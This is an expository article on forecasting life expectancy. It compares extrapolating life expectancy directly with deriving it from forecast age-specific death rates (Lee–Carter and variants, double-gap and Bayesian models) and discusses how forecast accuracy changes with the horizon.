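# Direct and indirect forecasts of life expectancy and other summary quantities, and how their accuracy changes with the horizon

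## What the two routes are

A pension planner can forecast life expectancy twenty or fifty years ahead in two ways. The direct route is to extend the yearly figures for life expectancy into the future. The indirect route is to forecast the death rate at every age and then calculate life expectancy from those rates. The same choice comes up with any summary figure calculated from several other series, such as an inflation rate built from the prices of many goods. The summary figure is called the aggregate, and the series behind it are its components.

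The choice of route can affect the age at which people receive a state pension. In the Netherlands, the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment sets the pension age five years ahead, using a forecast of remaining life expectancy at 65. Each extra year of life expectancy now adds eight months to the pension age, according to Statistics Netherlands' *State pension age*. The agency's *Forecast life expectancy for 65-year-olds in 2031 is 21 years*, from late 2025, puts the 2031 figure at 21.02 years. This indirect forecast uses a model of death rates and assumes that their long decline across Western Europe will continue. A direct forecast would use only the Dutch life expectancy series, which rose from 14.3 years in 1950 to 19.94 in 2024, an average of 0.076 years per year. Continuing that rise for seven more years gives about 20.5 in 2031. The two forecasts differ by about half a year, equivalent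 to a little over four months of pension age.

Part of that gap comes from the choice of which series to extend, but other choices also contribute. The direct forecast rises to 20.7 if the planner measures the average gain from 2000 instead of 1950, and the Dutch model also uses data from other countries.

Official forecasters use both routes. For its World Population Prospects, the UN projects women's life expectancy at birth directly. According to its *WPP2024 Methodology*, it uses a random walk with drift, in which each year's value is the previous year's value plus an expected gain and a random shock. The UK's Office for National Statistics uses the indirect route. For its 2026 bulletin *Past and projected period and cohort life tables*, it projected how fast the death rate would fall at each age, with the yearly fall settling at 1.1% for everyone up to 90, and calculated life expectancy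 from the resulting rates.

### Life expectancy and the life table

Period life expectancy at birth, written e0, is how long people would live on average if they faced one calendar year's death rates throughout their lives. Cohort life expectancy is the average length of life for people born in a given year, who face each later year's death rates as they age. In *A Forecast-driven Hierarchical Factor Model with Application to Mortality Data* (2021), the period calculation for a person aged x in year T uses the death rate for age x + j from year T, while the cohort calculation uses the rate for that age from year T + j.

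Period and cohort life expectancy can differ widely. For girls born in the UK in 2024, the Office for National Statistics gives a period figure of 83.3 years and a cohort figure of 90.2; for boys the figures are 79.4 and 86.9. The cohort figures are higher because the office expects death rates to keep falling during these children's lives. Even for past years, cohort figures usually need projected death rates because many members of the cohort are still alive, as the office explained in a 2023 article on the two measures. A period figure for a past year needs only that year's death rates, so it is easier to test a forecast against. From here on, "life expectancy" without a qualifier means the period measure.

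The calculation that leads from death rates to e0 is the life table. It begins with the death rate m at each age: the number of deaths divided by the person-years lived at that age during the year. (One person alive for a whole year contributes one person-year, and someone who dies halfway through contributes half.) The next step turns the rate into q, the probability that a person who reaches an age will die before reaching the next. For single years of age, Bergeron-Boucher, Kjærgaard and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of the choice of life table statistics when forecasting mortality*, give the standard formula:

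q = m / (1 + (1 − a)m)

Here a is the average fraction of the year lived by those who die in it. For an age group n years wide, the formula becomes q = nm / (1 + (n − a)m). The table below uses invented but fairly realistic death rates for four wide age groups, and assumes that deaths in each of the first three groups occur, on average, halfway through the interval.

| Ages | Death rate (m) | Probability of dying in the group (q) | Survivors at the start, of 100,000 born | Person-years lived in the group (thousands) |
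|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 0.0005 | 0.010 | 100,000 | 1,990 |
| 20–59 | 0.002 | 0.077 | 99,005 | 3,808 |
| 60–79 | 0.02 | 0.333 | 91,389 | 1,523 |
| 80 and over | 0.12 | 1 | 60,926 | 508 |

In the row for ages 60–79, the death rate is 0.02 and the group is 20 years wide, so q is 0.4 / 1.2, or one third. This is less than 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 because people who die during the 20 years are not exposed to the death rate for all of them. Of the 91,389 people who reach 60, 30,463 die before 80 and 60,926 survive. The survivors each live 20 years in the group and the others live 10 on average, which makes about 1,523,000 person-years. Everyone in the last group eventually dies, and at a constant death rate the average time left is 1/m, here 8.3 years.

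Adding up the last column gives 7,829,000 person-years. Shared among the 100,000 people born, that is 78.3 years each, and this is e0.

Real tables use the same calculation in finer steps. In the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* for the United States in 2023, a newborn boy's probability of dying within a year is 0.006015, so 99,399 of 100,000 boys reach their first birthday. Their probability of dying in the next year is 0.000479, so 99,351 reach their second. Continuing the calculation to the oldest ages gives a life expectancy at birth of 75.79 years for males and 81.06 for females.

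### Why the formula matters

Life expectancy is a non-linear function of the death rates. The effect of changing one rate depends on its starting level and on all the other rates. The four-group table shows both kinds of dependence. Suppose the death rate at 80 and over falls from 0.12 to 0.09, and later from 0.09 to 0.06. The two falls are equal, but the first raises the average time left at age 80 from 8.3 to 11.1 years, and the second adds twice as much, raising it to 16.7.

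How much e0 rises when the death rate at one age falls also depends on the death rates at other ages. If the death rate at 80 and over halves and nothing else changes, e0 rises by 5.1 years. If the rate at 60–79 has already halved, the same change adds 6.2 years, because more people live to 80 and benefit from it.

The two routes give the same forecast when the summary quantity is a plain sum and the model is a least-squares straight line fitted to the same years throughout. A country's total births, for example, are the sum of births to mothers of each age, so a change at one age changes the total by the same amount, whatever happens at other ages. A forecaster who fits a line to births at each age and adds up the forecasts gets the same number as one who fits a line to the total. For life expectancy at birth (e0), the two routes generally give different forecasts, even with the same kind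 of model and the same history, because a steady change in death rates need not produce a steady change in e0.

### Measuring how good a forecast was

The horizon, h, is the number of years between the last observation a forecaster used and the year being forecast. The Dutch forecast for 2031 used data up to 2024, so its horizon is seven years.

Nobody can score that forecast yet, so researchers compare methods by running backtests, in which they forecast past years using only earlier data and then compare the forecasts with what happened. Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues, for example, fitted their models to the years 1960–1999 and forecast life expectancy for 2000–2014, a 15-year horizon. Their longest horizon was 25 years, because with data from 1960 to 2014 a longer one would have left too few years for fitting the models. In any backtest, a longer horizon leaves fewer years for fitting,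 so long horizons are the hardest to test.

The error of a single forecast is the forecast minus the outcome. Statistics Netherlands had forecast 19.87 further years for 65-year-olds in 2024 and the outcome was 19.94, so the error was −0.07 years, or about 26 days too low. Three measures summarise many such errors, and a small invented backtest with errors of −0.5, −1.0 and +0.3 years is enough to show them:

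- The mean absolute error (MAE) ignores the signs and takes the average: (0.5 + 1.0 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.6 years.
- The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root: √((0.25 + 1.0 + 0.09) / 3) = 0.67 years.
- The bias is the average with the signs left in: (−0.5 − 1.0 + 0.3) / 3 = −0.4 years, so these forecasts were on the whole too low.

RMSE is never smaller than MAE, and it gives large misses extra weight. Bias shows whether a method's forecasts are consistently too high or too low, which the other two measures cannot show. A bias of zero does not by itself mean that a method is accurate, since one forecast two years too high and another two years too low average to zero. For a pension fund, consistent bias may well be worse than misses in both directions, because those partly offset each other over time, while forecasts that are always too low leave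 the fund short year after year.

The error reported for "a horizon of 15 years" may be the error in the fifteenth year alone or the average over all fifteen. If a forecast drifts from the true life expectancy by a further 0.05 years each year, the error in the fifteenth year is 0.75 years, while the average, as an MAE, is 0.40. Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues pooled the years within each forecast period and then averaged the resulting RMSEs over horizons from 5 to 25 years, so their summary figure depends a good deal on short-range accuracy.

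Tests also differ in which forecast errors they measure. *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* (2026) reports errors in life expectancy, in years, and in the logarithms of death rates by age. The death rate errors measure the accuracy of the components, so a planner who needs only e0 should look at the life expectancy errors.

*Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues, 2026) splits the mean squared error at each horizon into random noise that no model could predict, a squared bias and a variance. Bias here is the gap between the best possible forecast and the model's average forecast over all the data samples it might have been fitted to. The variance measures how much the forecast depends on the particular sample used. The noise typically grows with the horizon, so we should expect both routes to do worse further ahead. A comparison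 can show how much worse each one gets.

### The other meaning of "direct"

In statistics, "direct forecasting" usually means something different from what it means here. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) distinguishes direct from recursive strategies for forecasting several steps ahead. A recursive strategy fits a single model that predicts one step ahead, then feeds each prediction back in as if it were data to produce the next. A direct strategy fits a separate model for each horizon. *Beyond One-Step-Ahead Forecasting* (2014) traces the idea to a 1961 paper by Cox.

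To forecast life expectancy 15 years ahead with the recursive strategy, a forecaster fits a model of the change from one year to the next and applies it 15 times. With the direct strategy, the forecaster fits a model that relates each year's life expectancy to its value 15 years earlier and applies it once, so a forecast for 16 years ahead needs another model.

Errors in the early steps of a recursive forecast pass into all the later ones, as *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (2011) describes. The direct strategy avoids this, but it has to estimate a new set of parameters for each horizon. Wolff and colleagues found in simulations that this made its forecasts depend heavily on the particular sample.

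This choice is independent of the pension planner's. Both of the 15-year forecasts just described are direct in the planner's sense, because neither uses death rates by age. A forecaster could also take the indirect route with either strategy, by applying it to the death rate at each age and then calculating e0. From here on, "direct" means only forecasting an aggregate from a model of that aggregate.

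Demographers also use the word "direct" inconsistently. Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues write of "direct extrapolation of age-specific death rates", which is the indirect route, and a few pages later describe a model that forecasts the average number of years lived "directly", which is the direct route. The safe way to tell which route a study takes is to check which series went into the model.

### The question

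Current practice is a poor guide to which route is better. *Forecasting Inequalities in Survival to Retirement Age by Socioeconomic Status* reports that there is no consensus on the best model, but that many national statistical offices, including those of Denmark and Sweden, use some version of the Lee–Carter model. In that model, a single time index drives the death rates at all ages, so these offices use the indirect route. The UN uses the direct route, because its projections begin with life expectancy.

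There is reason to think the horizon matters, because small differences in trend add up. Two sensible forecasts that start from the same recent data will differ little one year ahead. But if one adds 0.05 years more to life expectancy per year than the other, they will be 0.05 years apart after one year and 2.5 years apart after fifty. The size of the gap doesn't show which forecast is closer to the truth, and a route that is more accurate at five years could be less accurate at fifty. The question is therefore which route is more accurate and whether the answer changes as the horizon grows.

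## The indirect route: from death rates by age to life expectancy

A forecaster who takes the indirect route using single years of age has to project about a hundred death rates before calculating life expectancy. In 1992 the demographers Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter proposed a method that requires forecasting only a single series. *Point and interval forecasts of mortality rates and life expectancy* (Shang, Booth and Hyndman, 2011) describes the Lee–Carter method as the usual benchmark for newer methods.

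### One index for all ages

The Lee–Carter model splits the logarithm of the death rate at age x in year t into three parts:

ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x)k(t) + e(x,t)

Here a(x) is the average log death rate at age x over the years used for fitting. The index k(t) tracks the general level of mortality. The sensitivity b(x) is how much the log death rate at age x changes when the index rises by one, and e(x,t) is what the other terms leave unexplained. Doubling every b and halving every k would give the same death rates, so Lee and Carter fixed the scale by making the b's sum to 1. They also made the k's sum to 0. These conventions do not affect the forecast.

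This example uses the four-group life table from the previous section and the invented sensitivities below. It assumes that the index falls by 0.05 a year, or by 1 over 20 years.

| Ages | Death rate now | Sensitivity (b) | Yearly fall in the rate | Death rate in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 0.0005 | 0.4 | 2.0% | 0.00034 |
| 20–59 | 0.002 | 0.3 | 1.5% | 0.00148 |
| 60–79 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1.0% | 0.0164 |
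| 80 and over | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.109 |

At ages 60–79, for instance, the log death rate falls by 0.2 × 1, which multiplies the rate by 0.82. Putting the four new rates through the life table gives a life expectancy of 80.8 years, up from 78.3.

The method's weak point is that it keeps the sensitivities fixed. In the example, the log death rate of the youngest group falls four times as fast as that of the oldest throughout the forecast, but real declines have been less regular. Booth, Maindonald and Smith (2002), in *Age-Time Interactions in Mortality Projection*, estimated the sensitivities for Australia separately for 1907–49, 1950–67 and 1968–99. The decline in death rates in early adulthood slowed from one period to the next until it was close to zero, while the decline at older ages sped up sharply. A forecaster who had fixed the sensitivities in 1949 would have predicted most of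 the later improvement at the wrong ages.

Fixed sensitivities also distort long-range forecasts, even when they describe the past well. If the index follows a straight line, the log death rate at each age does too, with its own slope, and lines with different slopes eventually move apart. Girosi and King (2007), in *Understanding the Lee-Carter Mortality Forecasting Method*, proved that the forecast age pattern must therefore become less smooth after some point. In their forecast for men in New Zealand, 20-year-olds die at a higher rate than 40-year-olds in 2060. This would barely change life expectancy, because few people die at either age, but a similar distortion among people in their seventies and eighties would change it much more.

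### Fitting the model

Fitting starts with a table of log death rates that has a row for each age and a column for each year. The forecaster averages each row to get a(x) and subtracts that average from the row. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, then finds a set of b's and a set of k's whose products best fit the remaining numbers by least squares. The full decomposition contains further pairs, called components, each accounting for less of the variation than the one before. Lee and Carter kept only the leading pair.

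How much this loses depends on the country. For male deaths from all causes, Girosi and King found that one component accounted for 98% of the variation in Japan and 93% in the United States, but only 70% in Denmark and 57% in Iceland. Wang and Lu (2005) point out in *Modelling and forecasting mortality distributions in England and Wales* that the decomposition also gives no standard errors for the a's, b's and k's.

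Another problem is that fitting the logarithms of death rates gives a 10% error at age 10 as much weight as a 10% error at age 80, although far more people die at 80, so the fitted rates can imply the wrong number of deaths. To correct this, Lee and Carter kept the a's and b's and recalculated k for each year so that the fitted rates, applied to the actual population, reproduced that year's total deaths. Booth and colleagues preferred to match the number of deaths at each age as closely as possible, and some forecasters make no adjustment.

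### Forecasting the index

The usual model for the index is a random walk with drift:

k(t) = k(t−1) + d + shock

The course handout *The Lee-Carter Model* (2017) works through the US case. The drift d is −0.365 a year, and the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.652. The index starts at −11.05 in 1989, and 61 years of drift bring it to −33.3 in 2050. The shocks are independent, so their combined standard deviation grows with the square root of the horizon, to 0.652 × √61 = 5.09. Converting the index into death rates and the death rates into a life table gives a life expectancy of 84.3 years in 2050, with a 95% interval from 80.7 to 87.7. The interval covers only the future shocks and would be wider if it also allowed for error in the estimated drift.

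The estimated drift is the last value of the index minus the first, divided by the number of years between them, so the values in between do not affect it. Girosi and King showed that the resulting forecast is very close to one made without the index, by drawing a straight line through the first and last log death rates at each age and extending it. A Lee–Carter forecast for 2050 therefore depends heavily on the year in which the data begin.

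Forecasters have chosen very different starting years. In their comparison of methods, Shang and colleagues fitted the original version to Swedish data from 1751 onward and other versions to data from 1950. Booth and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing the year. For each possible starting year, they compared how well the model fitted the deaths when the index could move freely and when it had to follow a straight line. They then looked for the point where adding earlier years made the straight-line fit much worse.

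For Australia, the rule gave 1968 as the starting year, while 1950 was among the worst choices. The forecast from the 1968–99 data had life expectancy rising from 79.6 years in 1999 to 92.0 in 2050. The official Australian projection of the time, which assumed that the yearly gains would shrink to nothing by 2051, reached only 84.9. The starting year also mattered at shorter horizons. Until 2027, the forecast from the 1907–99 data was below the official projection and the forecast from the 1968–99 data was above it. The rule makes the choice of starting year less arbitrary, but a good straight-line fit to the past does not guarantee that the line will continue.

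### The starting-year problem

The original Lee–Carter method starts its forecast from the death rates that the model fits to the last year of data, which can differ from the observed rates. Lee and Miller (2001), in *Evaluating the performance of the Lee-Carter method for forecasting mortality*, found that this mismatch gave the United States forecast an initial error of 0.6 years of life expectancy. A random walk with drift fitted to life expectancy itself avoids this error because it starts from the last observed value.

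Forecasters can correct this by starting from the latest observed death rates and using the model only for the changes that follow. They replace a(x) with the log death rates for the latest year and reset the index to zero. But anything unusual about that year, such as a bad winter for influenza, then carries over into every later year of the forecast.

In *Comparing strategies for matching mortality forecasts to the most recently observed data*, Stoeldraijer, van Duin and colleagues (2018) measured this trade-off in eight European countries. They forecast life expectancy at 65 using data ending in each year from 2005 to 2014, with fitted rates, the last observed rates, or observed rates averaged over two to five years as the starting point. They also checked how much the forecast for 2020 changed with each added year of data. The table gives averages over the eight countries, in years of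 life expectancy.

| Starting rates | Mean absolute error, one year ahead | Mean absolute error, five years ahead | Standard deviation of the yearly revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted by the model | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Last observed year | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Average of two years | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Average of five years | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Observed rates from the last year gave the smallest errors on average, and their advantage over fitted rates was as large five years ahead as one year ahead. However, fitted rates did best in Belgium one year ahead and in Spain five years ahead. A two-year average was almost as accurate as the last year's rates and noticeably steadier. That steadiness is probably worth the small loss of accuracy for a government that, like the Dutch one, sets a pension age from each new forecast.

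### Three changes to the method

Lee and Miller's own version starts the forecast from observed rates. It uses only data from 1950 onward, because the age pattern of decline in the United States was different in 1900–1949. It also adjusts the index so that each year's fitted rates reproduce the observed life expectancy instead of the total number of deaths, so this step no longer requires population figures. The sensitivities remain fixed after 1950, and the Australian results show that 1950 is not a good starting year for the data everywhere.

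Hyndman and Ullah's 2007 method addresses noisy data and the loss of information from using a single component. Death rates at ages with few deaths fluctuate from year to year. The variance of a log death rate is roughly one divided by the number of deaths, so the typical error is about 32% with 10 deaths and about 3% with 1,000. Without smoothing, this noise makes the estimated sensitivities jagged across ages, and the resulting jaggedness in the forecast death rates grows with the horizon as the index changes more. Hyndman and Ullah therefore first fit a smooth curve across ages for each year. The fit gives more weight to ages with more deaths, and the curve cannot decrease above age 65, as Shang (2016) explains in *Mortality and life expectancy forecasting for a group of populations*.

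The method then keeps several components, each with its own index and its own forecast. Shang and colleagues used six. Because the indices can move at different speeds, the ages at which mortality falls fastest can change over time, which is impossible with one index. Extra components always improve the fit to past data, but their value for a forecast depends on whether their indices can be predicted. When Booth and colleagues fitted the first component to Australian data, the remaining errors followed particular birth cohorts as they aged. A second component removed most of that pattern, but its index had no straight-line trend, and they did not try to forecast it.

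A third group of methods forecasts the age distribution of deaths instead of death rates. This distribution is the number of people who die at each age out of 100,000 born into the life table. These methods are still indirect because they derive life expectancy from the forecast deaths at each age. Shang and Haberman (2025), in *Forecasting age distribution of deaths*, suggest that the constant rates of decline in Lee–Carter may explain why its forecast death rates have tended to be too high. The deaths in a life table must add up to 100,000, so a death avoided at 60 is counted at a later age. When the distribution shifts steadily towards older ages, the death rate at a given age need not fall by the same percentage each year.

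Deaths at each age can't be forecast separately, because the results might not add up to the fixed total or might even be negative. Statisticians call such data compositional and transform them before forecasting. One established transformation uses logarithms of ratios. In Shang and Haberman's description, the forecaster divides the deaths at each age by their geometric mean over the years, takes logs, forecasts the main components and reverses the steps. This method fails if a year has no deaths at some age, because zero has no logarithm.

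Shang and Haberman's alternative uses the cumulative share D, the proportion of people who have died by each age:

1. Add up the deaths from age 0 to get D at every age.
2. Convert each D below 1 to ln(D / (1 − D)), which can take any value.
3. Forecast the converted values with principal components, much as in the Hyndman–Ullah method.
4. Convert the forecasts back to shares and subtract neighbouring ages to recover the deaths at each age.

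In the four-group table, 39,074 of the 100,000 die before 80, so D is 0.39 and the converted value is −0.44. If the forecast lowers that value to −0.8, D falls to 0.31. About 8,000 deaths move from before 80 to 80 or later, and the total is still 100,000 because D at the final age is 1 by definition. An isolated age with no deaths causes no problem because the cumulative share stays the same there.

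The usual life-table steps convert the deaths at each age into life expectancy, as Shang and Haberman (2025) set out in *Forecasting age distribution of deaths across countries*. They applied both transformations to 24 countries, with horizons up to 20 years. However, they measured accuracy by comparing whole distributions of deaths, and a method can do well on such measures without giving the best forecast of life expectancy.

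### What age and cohort detail can add

The strongest argument for the indirect route is that some causes of change are visible only in data broken down by age or year of birth. In Australia, life expectancy rose early in the twentieth century mainly because fewer young people died of infectious diseases. From about 1970, the main cause was a fall in deaths from chronic diseases at older ages. The life expectancy series alone shows a rise in both periods, but not that its cause changed.

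Smoking is probably the best case, because its effects on mortality appear decades later and follow birth cohorts. Li and Raftery (2019), in *Accounting for Smoking in Forecasting Mortality and Life Expectancy*, used lung cancer deaths to estimate the share of deaths due to smoking at each age from 40 upward. Among men, that share rose from one birth cohort to the next, peaked and then declined. People who will be 70 in twenty years are 50 now, so some of the evidence about their smoking is already available.

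If the death rate at some age is 0.02 and smoking causes a quarter of the deaths, the rate without smoking would be 0.015. If a later cohort reaches that age with a smoking share of only 10%, its death rate will be 0.015 / 0.9, or 0.0167, which is 17% lower even if nothing else improves. A direct forecaster could add a national smoking rate to the model, but that figure does not show which cohorts smoked or when they will reach the ages at which most people die.

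Li and Raftery's method combines the direct and indirect routes. They remove smoking deaths from the rates at each age, calculate what life expectancy would have been without them, and forecast that figure directly. They then convert the forecast into death rates by age, add the projected smoking deaths back, and calculate life expectancy again. This lets a forecaster use cohort information about smoking without forecasting every death rate from its own past.

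Forecasts of death rates by age can also separate causes of death. The US Social Security Administration's *2026 Long Range Demographic Assumptions* give separate yearly reductions in death rates for five age groups and six groups of causes, including cancer, cardiovascular disease and dementia. An expert who expects progress against heart disease but not dementia can put that view into the forecast. However, this requires more assumptions, any of which may be wrong.

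The UK's official projection combines age and cohort detail with expert judgement. For its April 2026 projections, the Office for National Statistics fitted an age-period-cohort model to data from 1975 to 2024, weighting every year equally. The model separates the yearly improvement in mortality into a usual rate for each age, an effect of the calendar year and an effect of the year of birth. If people born in a certain period have seen unusually fast improvement, the forecast can carry some of that forward as they grow older. The office models infants and the very old separately.

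This detail matters less as the horizon grows. The office moves the improvement rates for all ages up to 90 towards the common 1.1% a year, so that they are halfway there by the ninth year and reach it by 2049. Between ages 91 and 110, the long-term improvement rate tapers to zero. The office chose 1.1% after analysing past trends and consulting a panel of experts, and its alternative projections use 0.5% and 1.9%.

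Under the main assumption, life expectancy at birth in 2049 is 85.95 years for women and 82.40 for men, about 2.7 and 3.0 years more than in 2024. The Government Actuary's Department uses the projections to value pensions, according to its bulletin *2024-based population projections* (2026). For a pension due in fifty years, the single long-term rate may well matter more than all the age and cohort effects the model estimates from the past.

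## The direct route: extrapolating life expectancy itself

If a single long-run rate largely determines a fifty-year forecast, a forecaster might reasonably extrapolate life expectancy directly instead of forecasting death rates. The simplest method uses only the first and last observed values and the number of years between them.

### A random walk with drift

The Lee–Carter method uses a random walk with drift to forecast its index. The direct route applies the same model to life expectancy:

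e(t) = e(t−1) + d + shock

Here e(t) is life expectancy in year t and d is its average yearly gain. If n is the last year of data, the forecast for h years later is

e(n) + hd

In *Point and interval forecasts of age-specific life expectancies* (2012), Shang fitted this model separately to the remaining life expectancy at each age, as an alternative to Lee–Carter and its relatives. Setting d to zero gives an even simpler benchmark, in which life expectancy stays at its last observed value.

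The forecast can go wrong because of future shocks or because the estimate of d is wrong. If each shock has variance s², the independent shocks add up to a variance of hs² after h years, as they do for the Lee–Carter index. The estimate of d is the average of the T yearly changes in the data, so its variance is s²/T. The forecast multiplies any error in d by h, which multiplies the variance by h². Together:

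variance of the forecast error = hs² + h²s²/T

Suppose life expectancy rose from 72 to 82 over the past 50 years and the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.3 years. The drift is then 0.2 years per year, which gives the following forecasts.

| Horizon (years) | Forecast | Variance from shocks | Variance from error in the drift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.2 | 0.09 | 0.002 | 81.6 to 82.8 |
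| 10 | 84.0 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 82.0 to 86.0 |
| 25 | 87.0 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 83.4 to 90.6 |
| 50 | 92.0 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 86.1 to 97.9 |

Error in the estimated drift accounts for 2% of the forecast variance after one year and half of it after 50. Its share is half whenever the forecast horizon is as long as the history, and more than half at longer horizons.

Even the widest of these intervals assumes that the true drift never changes. If the average annual gain fell from 0.2 to 0.1 years tomorrow, the 50-year forecast would be five years too high. Because the drift can change, the forecast also depends on which years of data are used. Torri (2009), in *Coherent mortality forecasting via the aggregate measure of life expectancy*, fitted ARIMA models, a broad family of time-series models that includes the random walk with drift, to life expectancy over different spans of years. The forecasts varied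 so much with the span that she tested for structural breaks, which are dates at which the trend changed.

### The case for a straight line

A constant drift makes sense only if life expectancy has risen by roughly the same amount each year. Two studies from 2002 supported this assumption. In one of them, White found a linear trend in life expectancy for both sexes combined in 21 industrial countries between 1955 and 1995, according to Pascariu's *Modelling and forecasting mortality* (2018). *Bayesian Probabilistic Projections of Life Expectancy for All Countries* (Raftery, Chunn and colleagues, 2013) reports that the straight line also fitted those countries better than the Lee–Carter assumption of steady percentage changes in death rates.

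The other study, *Broken limits to life expectancy* (2002) by Oeppen and Vaupel, looked at the highest national life expectancy in each year since 1840. Swedish women held the record in 1840, at a little over 45 years, and Japanese women held it at the end of the period, at almost 85. The line they fitted to the women's record rises by 0.243 years per year, or about three months, and accounts for 99.2% of the variation. The men's record rose more slowly, by 0.222 years per year.

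No single country produced this regularity. When one leading country slows down, another can overtake it, so the record can rise steadily even when national series do not. *The double-gap life expectancy forecasting model* (Pascariu, Canudas-Romo and Vaupel, 2017) reports that the record for life expectancy at birth passed between countries more than 15 times from 1950 to 2014, with five countries holding it over that period. A forecaster who applies the slope of 0.243 to one country assumes that its life expectancy will rise as fast as the record.

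The slope also depends on the period. Pascariu and his co-authors estimate it at 0.21 for 1950–2014. Vallin and Meslé (2009) argue in *The Segmented Trend Line of Highest Life Expectancies* for several lines with different slopes instead of one.

### Forecasting the gap to the record

A forecaster can model how far a country's life expectancy is behind the record instead of assuming that the country keeps pace with it. Vaupel and Schnabel (2004) proposed this in *Forecasting Best-Practice Life Expectancy to Forecast National Life Expectancy* as a way to handle many countries at once, since comparing each country with one common standard is simpler than relating every country to every other.

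Torri and Vaupel (2012), in *Forecasting life expectancy in an international context*, turned the idea into a method with two stages. They first forecast the record with an ARIMA model. They then forecast the country's gap and subtract it:

national life expectancy = record − gap

They tried two models for the gap. In the first, geometric Brownian motion, the logarithm of the gap follows a random walk with drift, so the gap grows or shrinks by a random percentage each year. If a gap of four years shrinks by an average of 2% a year, then after 50 years it will be about 1.5 years, and the country's life expectancy will have risen about 2.5 years more than the record. The second model adds mean reversion, which pulls the gap back towards a typical size.

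Because every country's forecast includes the same record, the forecasts tend to rise and fall together. Torri and Vaupel consider this a key advantage because national life expectancies are correlated. But any error in the forecast record also affects every country's forecast.

Both models use the logarithm of the gap, which keeps the gap above zero. A country that is behind can therefore approach the record but never reach it. Pascariu and colleagues object that Japan rose from a very low life expectancy after the Second World War to the highest of any country. They also point out that Torri and Vaupel's method ignores the connection between women's and men's life expectancy.

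### The double-gap model

The model that Pascariu and colleagues propose in its place deals with both objections. It has four steps:

1. Fit a straight line to the record for women since 1950 and extend it.
2. Forecast the gap between this line and life expectancy for women in the country concerned. Subtracting the gap from the line gives the forecast for women.
3. Forecast the gap between women and men in that country. Subtracting it from the women's figure gives the forecast for men.
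4. Simulate many futures, with correlated errors in the line and the two gaps, to obtain prediction intervals.

The first gap is measured from the fitted line, not from the record itself, so it can be negative, and a country can rise above the line and become the new record holder. Each country has its own ARIMA model for this gap. For American women the best model was a random walk without drift, which keeps the expected gap at its current size. For Swedish women the gap widens by about 0.03 years a year.

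The model for the gap between the sexes, G, uses data from all 38 countries and regions in the study. For life expectancy at birth, the equation is

G(t) = 0.213 + 0.822 G(t−1) + 0.160 G(t−2) − 0.027 × (women's life expectancy − 75) + shock

The term in brackets counts as zero while women's life expectancy is below 75. If the gap has been 5 years for two years running and women's life expectancy is 83, the equation narrows it to about 4.9 years. Once women's life expectancy passes 86, where there is little data on the gap, the model switches to a random walk without drift. The model also keeps the gap within its historical range of about 1 to 13.7 years.

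The table compares the resulting forecasts for women with Lee–Carter forecasts from the same study. Both methods used data for 1950–2014.

| Women in | Life expectancy in 2014 | Double-gap forecast for 2050 | Lee–Carter forecast for 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 81.5 | 88.9 | 85.9 |
| France | 85.4 | 92.8 | 91.1 |
| Sweden | 84.1 | 90.4 | 88.6 |

The American forecast rises by about seven and a half years over 36 years, because the line rises by 0.21 years a year and the expected gap does not change. Lee–Carter forecasts a gain of only 4.4 years for American women over the same period.

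The double-gap model has no upper limit on life expectancy. Its long-run forecasts depend on record life expectancy continuing to rise at its slope since 1950, and on each country following the record at a distance suggested by its own history. Pascariu and colleagues warn against using any model to forecast indefinitely far ahead, and they consider the choice of historical period at least as important as the choice of model.

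### Gains that depend on the current level

A straight line fits life expectancy better in rich countries than in the world as a whole. Life expectancy tends to rise slowly where it is very low, because the first public health measures spread gradually. It tends to rise faster in the middle of the range, as vaccination and better living standards save many infants and children, and slowly again where it is high, because most of the remaining gains come from diseases of old age, which are harder to prevent, and preventing them adds fewer years of life.

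Raftery and colleagues therefore let the drift depend on the current level of life expectancy. Their model works in five-year steps:

e(t+1) = e(t) + g(e(t)) + shock

The expected gain, g, is a double-logistic function, the sum of two S-shaped curves. The first raises the gain as life expectancy climbs out of the lowest range, and the second brings it down again. In the notation of Li and Raftery:

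g(e) = w / (1 + exp(−(4.4/a₂)(e − a₁ − 0.5a₂))) + (z − w) / (1 + exp(−(4.4/a₄)(e − a₁ − a₂ − a₃ − 0.5a₄)))

The gain grows as life expectancy rises from a₁ to a₁ + a₂, stays high for the next a₃ years of life expectancy, and shrinks over the following a₄. The parameter w is roughly the largest five-year gain, and z is the gain that remains at very high life expectancies. The constant 4.4 makes each S-curve complete the middle 80% of its rise within its interval.

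The UN had already been using such curves, without the shocks. An analyst looked at a country's recent progress and chose one of five ready-made curves, from very slow to very fast. The medium curve for men has a₁ to a₄ equal to 15.77, 40.97, 0.21 and 19.82, with w = 2.93 and z = 0.40. With these values, the formula gives the following gains.

| Men's life expectancy now | Expected gain over five years |
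|---|---|
| 30 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 2.3 |
| 70 | 1.2 |
| 80 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 0.4 |

Raftery and colleagues replaced the analyst's choice with a Bayesian hierarchical model. Each country has its own six parameters, but the model treats them as draws from a worldwide distribution, which it estimates at the same time. The forecast for a country with an erratic or uninformative history therefore depends more on data from other countries. The original study used men's life expectancy in 158 countries from 1950 to 2005.

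In Latvia, for example, male life expectancy was 62.5 years in 1950 and 61.9 in the early 1990s, after a sharp fall. A random walk with drift fitted to those years would forecast a slow decline that never ends. The Bayesian model, fitted to data up to 1995, forecast a recovery, though its 80% interval for the next five years still included a further fall. In the model, countries can also overtake one another. About a third of all pairs of countries switched order between 1950 and 2005, and the model gives a 24% probability that a pair will do so in the following 55 years.

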